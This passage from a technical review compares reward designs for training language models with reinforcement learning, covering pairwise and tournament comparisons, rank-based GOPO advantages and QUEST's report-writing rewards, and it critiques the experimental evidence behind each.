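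They then replaced the comparisons with separate scores but kept the diversity bonus. The style rating fell to 4.22, which they take as evidence that comparisons are critical. But ordinary GRPO, which also uses separate scores, reached 4.88 without the bonus, so the bonus had probably overwhelmed the scores. It is fairer to compare the two methods without the bonus. Pairwise comparisons then reached 4.97, a small gain over 4.88 near the top of the scale.

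Cao and colleagues don't name the judge that supplied the training rewards, and they used no human judges. They used a separate reward model to rate longer conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Policies trained on comparisons scored 0.02 to 0.18 points higher than those trained with GRPO at all three model sizes.

### Do tournaments lose information?

A tournament makes fewer comparisons than a full round of all pairs, so it should work slightly worse, and ArenaRL's results fit this. With eight answers per group, comparing all pairs gave a win rate of 32.9% on the travel task, and seeded tournaments, which take about 14 comparisons, gave 32.5%. That difference is far too small to detect with 250 test requests. Double elimination with a random draw takes about as many comparisons as a seeded tournament but reached 30.2%. Comparing each of the other seven answers only with the first gave 27.8%.

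Tournament-GRPO reports that comparing responses in a tournament can work better than comparing every pair. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web searches and tested it on Deep Research Bench, where the model scored 32.1 before this training. The training times are for the first pass through the data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
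|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The setting with three tournaments had the best score in the table after one pass, but the worst of the four tournament settings after two. The setting with four tournaments did much better after the second pass than after the first. Since each result comes from a single training run, these swings suggest that chance strongly affects the scores. Yang and colleagues compare the best of ten tournament settings with one run on all pairs, which favours the tournaments. On average, the ten settings scored 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, only about one point more than all pairs.

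Shen and colleagues found the opposite, with all-pairs comparison scoring four points higher than tournaments. Each team had adapted the other methods to its own task and used a single judge for both training and evaluation (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in Tournament-GRPO). Together, the three papers don't establish that either format produces a better policy. The argument for tournaments is that they need fewer comparisons, especially in large groups.

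The number of calls understates the computation required, however. One tournament took seven calls per prompt and separate scoring took eight, but training with the tournament took five times as long. Shen and colleagues counted the tokens that the judge processed over the whole of training: 0.07 billion for separate scoring, 0.58 billion for all pairs and 2.00 billion for MatrixReward. With 1.4 billion more tokens than all pairs, MatrixReward scored 1.2 points above the plain win rate. When the judge gave its verdicts on all criteria in one call, MatrixReward used 0.52 billion tokens and scored 0.4 points above the plain win rate.

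Judging by separate criteria didn't help by itself; the improvement came from how Shen and colleagues combined the criteria. When they averaged the win rates on the criteria, using the same weights, the policy scored 59.8, two points below the policy trained on one overall verdict per pair.

How pairwise rewards compare with separate scores also depends on the scoring method. In Tournament-GRPO, one version of GRPO fell back to the untrained model's 32.1 after two passes, but GDPO, which standardises the scores on each criterion before combining them, reached 50.7 and matched the result from comparing all pairs. The averages in the table don't show this difference.

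### Keeping only the order of the scores

When a judge's verdicts form a consistent ranking, the answers' win counts are evenly spaced. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) produce the same spacing without making pairwise comparisons during training. They score the answers with a reward model and keep only their order. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They discard the size of the score differences because they consider a reward model fitted to pairwise choices more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

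Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, which mostly teaches the policy to avoid the last one. GOPO gives them advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. This makes use of the small differences among the top three, but it also amplifies any noise in those differences and penalises the third answer, which scored almost as high as the first.

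Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summaries and chat, with eight answers per prompt. GPT-5, which was not used in training, then compared answers from the policies trained with GOPO and GRPO. GOPO's answers usually won, but not by much. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and the randomness of the sampling. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps.

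Larger updates could explain some of this speed. For a group of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 in GOPO and 1 in GRPO, so GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger. Choi and colleagues prove that this increases the random part of the gradient, and note that the policy moves away from the reference policy faster. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would test whether the ranking itself helps. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, where a model judge supplied the scores, GOPO averaged 53.5, slightly worse than GRPO's 54.8.

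### QUEST's two failures

Methods that compare answers within a group always give the policy opponents at its own level. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen with a stronger opponent. QUEST is a family of models with 2 to 35 billion parameters that search the web and answer questions or write reports. The team released the models, data and training scripts, and described two failed reward designs for reports.

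In the first design, a judge read each report alone and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points for satisfying each criterion fully, partly or not at all. About half of the reports received a total close to 1, so the reward barely differed between good and bad reports. Xie and colleagues suspect that a judge tends to be generous when it has nothing to compare a report against.

They then had the judge compare each of the policy's reports with one by a stronger teacher model. A win was worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The policy's early reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so almost every reward was 0. Both failures have the same effect on GRPO, because if all the reports in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero, whether that reward is 1 or 0.

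Comparing the policy's reports with each other would have avoided the second failure, since whenever one report lost, another would have won. But Xie and colleagues also needed the score earlier in training, to decide which of another model's reports were good enough to imitate, and a report can win within its group without meeting that standard.

Their final design keeps the reference report but replaces the verdict with two scores. The judge sees both reports and rates each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average gives a total for each report, and the policy's share is

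share = policy's total / (policy's total + reference's total).

A fixed scale then converts the share into a reward. For example, if the reference report's average is 8:

| Average for the policy's report | Share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.500 or more | 1 |
| 7.5 | 0.484 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.429 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0 |

A report that loses to the reference can now earn a higher reward than a worse report. The steps also keep tiny changes in the judge's scores from changing the reward, except near a boundary. But the ceiling returns once the policy catches up with the reference, because reports that average 8 and 10 both earn 1. A developer would then need a stronger reference or comparisons within the group.

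The final reward also depends on citations. It is s · (0.75 + 0.25f), where s is the reward from the table and f is the share of checkable citations that support their claims. A report that fails the task therefore gets a low reward even if its citations are good.

Xie and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs of reports that they had ranked with the same kind of criteria. Training was unstable, tended to overfit and didn't improve the reports. They suggest that long reports differ in too many ways for a small difference in score to identify the better one reliably.

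The judge during reinforcement learning was a small model, Qwen3-4B. To see how much this mattered, the team had GPT-OSS-20B judge the same three reports on each of 45 tasks. The two judges ranked the reports identically on 28 tasks, differed by one swap of neighbouring reports on 12, and differed by two swaps on 5. Most disagreements were over reports with similar scores, but those are also the cases where a policy can learn the most from a reliable judge.

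Reinforcement learning substantially improved QUEST's scores on report-writing benchmarks. One of them, DeepResearch Bench, uses the same four broad criteria as the reward, so some of that gain may come from training on the benchmark's own criteria. Xie and colleagues therefore also asked four people to rank reports on 100 of its tasks without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's system had the best average rank at 1.83, followed by Google's at 2.09, QUEST at 2.29 and Tongyi DeepResearch at 3.79. These readers clearly preferred QUEST's reports to those of Tongyi DeepResearch, which QUEST had imitated to learn how to do research. But the ranking doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because GPT-5.2 had polished the reports that QUEST imitated and the comparison doesn't include a version of QUEST without reinforcement learning.
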